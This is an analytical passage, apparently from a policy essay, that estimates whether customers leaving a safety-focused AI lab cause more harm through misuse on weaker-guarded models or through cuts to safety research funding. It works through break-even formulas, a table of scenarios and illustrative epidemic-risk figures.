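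Hosting companies can still provide some protection after a model's weights are released, as long as the model is too large for most attackers to run themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within about a year. After that, attackers can run a comparable model on their own hardware without anyone's permission or help.

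### The break-even point

The two harms are equal when

A × G × H = R × P × S × N × K

In the earlier illustrations, 100,000 accounts leave and add 3.5 unblocked users (A × G), and $5 billion of lost revenue removes $75 million of safety work (R × P × S). If nobody replaces that work, N is 1, and the condition becomes

3.5 × H = $75 million × K

K = H ÷ $21.4 million

The two harms are equal if $21.4 million of safety work removes as much risk as one extra unblocked user adds. If others replace enough of the lost work to cut the loss to $55 million, the break-even amount falls to $15.7 million.

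Applying this result requires an estimate of H. Suppose the cheap model has reached Righetti's thresholds, and one in 5,000 unblocked users wants to start an epidemic. That fraction is invented, but the other figures are his estimates for science and engineering graduates: AI enables another 10% of them to make a virus, 26% of those who can make one avoid being stopped, and 20% of releases become epidemics.

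1/5,000 × 10% × 26% × 20% ≈ 1 per million

At that value of H, the 3.5 users together add 3.5 per million to yearly risk. To offset that, each dollar of the $75 million in safety funding would have to remove about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of yearly risk. The $75 million would have paid for 100 researchers, who were expected to reduce risk by 25 per million in the example about loss of control. The harm from lost funding is therefore about seven times as large as the harm from misuse, but different assumptions could easily reverse this ranking.

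| Change to the example | Usage-layer harm, per million | Funding-layer harm, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 25 |
| The shift adds 135 unblocked users, the top of the earlier range | 135 | 25 |
| One in 500 unblocked users wants to start an epidemic | 35 | 25 |
| The average departing account paid $500 a year | 350 | 25 |
| The cheap model can't yet help make a virus | 0 | 25 |
| Managers protect the safety budget | 3.5 | 0 |
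| The researchers are a tenth as likely to find the method | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Investors also withdraw, and safety loses $500 million | 3.5 | 167 |

The two illustrations describe the same shift only if each of the 100,000 accounts paid $50,000 a year, which is reasonable for businesses. At $500 each, $5 billion of lost revenue means 10 million accounts have left, and the number of harmful users among them grows a hundredfold if their share stays the same. Losing a million small subscriptions is therefore a bigger worry for misuse than losing one large bank, though losing the bank may hurt research more.

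A single person could also reverse the result. Suppose one of the displaced users is a trained biologist who wants to start an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of such people who could make a virus from 20% to 40%, 65% of those able to make one avoid being stopped, and 20% of releases spread. If the old lab would have kept this person from getting that help, the move adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, or 26,000 in a million, which is about a thousand times the funding effect. But such people are so rare that most shifts would displace none of them.

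Righetti's totals can be used to check the whole calculation. In his scenario, AI help adds 8,500 per million worldwide. To match the 25 per million from lost research, the customer shift would have to be the reason that about 0.3% of would-be attackers got that help. Even 0.3% may be too high, because these people are actively looking for a way to make a weapon and can download the same model whether or not customers shift.

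### When each effect dominates

Usage-layer harm is most likely to be the larger harm in the months after models with a dangerous ability become downloadable, when some capable attackers still use guarded models out of habit. It grows if an app company changes its default model and moves many small accounts at once, and if the lab they left was good at catching such attackers. It is also larger if the lab protects its safety budget or its safety research isn't achieving much, because little useful research is then lost.

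Lost safety funding does more harm than misuse when the customers who leave are mostly honest businesses with large bills, the lab expects the loss to last, and its managers cut safety along with everything else. The harm is larger if the work they cut would have helped with systems much more capable than today's, and if nobody outside the lab can do it. Most of the traffic that moved in 2026 seems to have been ordinary business use, which makes it more likely that lost funding is the larger harm. But a lab with Anthropic's reserves may not have cut any safety work yet.

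Lost revenue could also lower the risk. In the earlier illustration, the lab cut its spending by $1.5 billion, of which $1 billion was for chips it no longer needed, $75 million was for safety and $425 million was for other work. If all of that other work made models more capable, the funding effect lowers risk on net when a dollar of capability work adds more than about 18% as much risk as a dollar of safety work removes. The labs and their critics disagree about how large that ratio is. The usage effect can also lower risk, when people with harmful aims move to a model that can't do what they want.

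### Whether both effects are negligible

For one customer, both effects are negligible. In the earlier illustration, a company that takes $1 million of annual business away from a lab reduces safety spending by $15,000. That adds 0.005 per million to the yearly risk, or one chance in 200 million. If the company wasn't asking for anything harmful, its move doesn't shift any misuse elsewhere either.

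Counting both misuse and lost safety funding, the loss of $5 billion adds 28.5 per million to the risk of an outbreak, which is about 1.4% of the 0.2% yearly risk that Parry and colleagues' forecasters settled on. A government with limited time would probably do more good by requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders than by trying to win customers back for Anthropic.

A lasting loss across the whole industry is harder to dismiss. Suppose the leading labs together earn $100 billion a year less than they otherwise would, cut spending by half that amount, and take 3% of the cut from safety. Safety spending then falls by $1.5 billion a year, 20 times as much as in the earlier example. If the harm grows in proportion, it comes to 500 per million, or 0.05%, a year. Over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. With 20 times as many departures, usage-layer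 harm rises to 70 per million.

This scenario assumes a severe loss of revenue. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that the labs earned about $122 billion from enterprise deployment in 2026, and they would have to forgo revenue equal to most of that every year. The proportional estimate is also crude, because losing half the work does less than half the damage if managers cut the least useful projects first. But $1.5 billion could be most of the labs' safety spending, and a cut that deep would reach the most important projects. Foundations and governments could replace $75 million a year if they tried hard, but they have never spent anything close to $1.5 billion a year on this research.

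A loss of this size would also slow the development of more capable models, because the labs would cut $48.5 billion of other spending. Anthropic and OpenAI might be unable to pay for their next generation of data centers. For a loss this large, the main uncertainty is whether it would do more harm than good. A critic of the labs could accept every number in the calculation and still welcome the result, because the future system that the lost research was meant to control might be delayed by years or never built.

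### When prices collapse

A collapse in AI prices could cause both harms at once, by spreading use to endpoints with weaker safeguards and reducing the labs' budgets. Adding the estimates for the two harms can then give the wrong total.

Estimating the two harms separately and adding them sometimes overstates the total. Suppose a lab has 105 harmful users and stops 90% of them. If five move to an endpoint that stops 20%, the number of unblocked users rises by 3.5. If all 105 stay but budget cuts reduce the lab's success rate to 80%, the number rises by 10.5. The sum is 14, but if both things happen, the true increase is 13.5, because the lab's weakened safeguards don't affect the five who left.

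In other cases the effects multiply. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 5% chance of success if researchers develop a new defense, and a 10% chance if they don't. If cheap models attract another 20 attackers, the expected number of successful attacks rises from five to six. If the research loses its funding instead, the number rises from five to ten. If both happen, it rises to 12, an increase of seven, while the separate increases add up to only six. The combination is worst when it delays defenses that protect everyone, such as finding and fixing flaws in widely used software, because more people are then exposed to more attackers.

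Falling prices could also change how far open-weight models lag behind the labs' models. If the labs can no longer afford to stay half a year ahead, defenders get less warning before a dangerous ability spreads. But if the cheaper developers depend on copying the labs' models, slower progress at the labs also slows those developers, and the ability arrives later for everyone.
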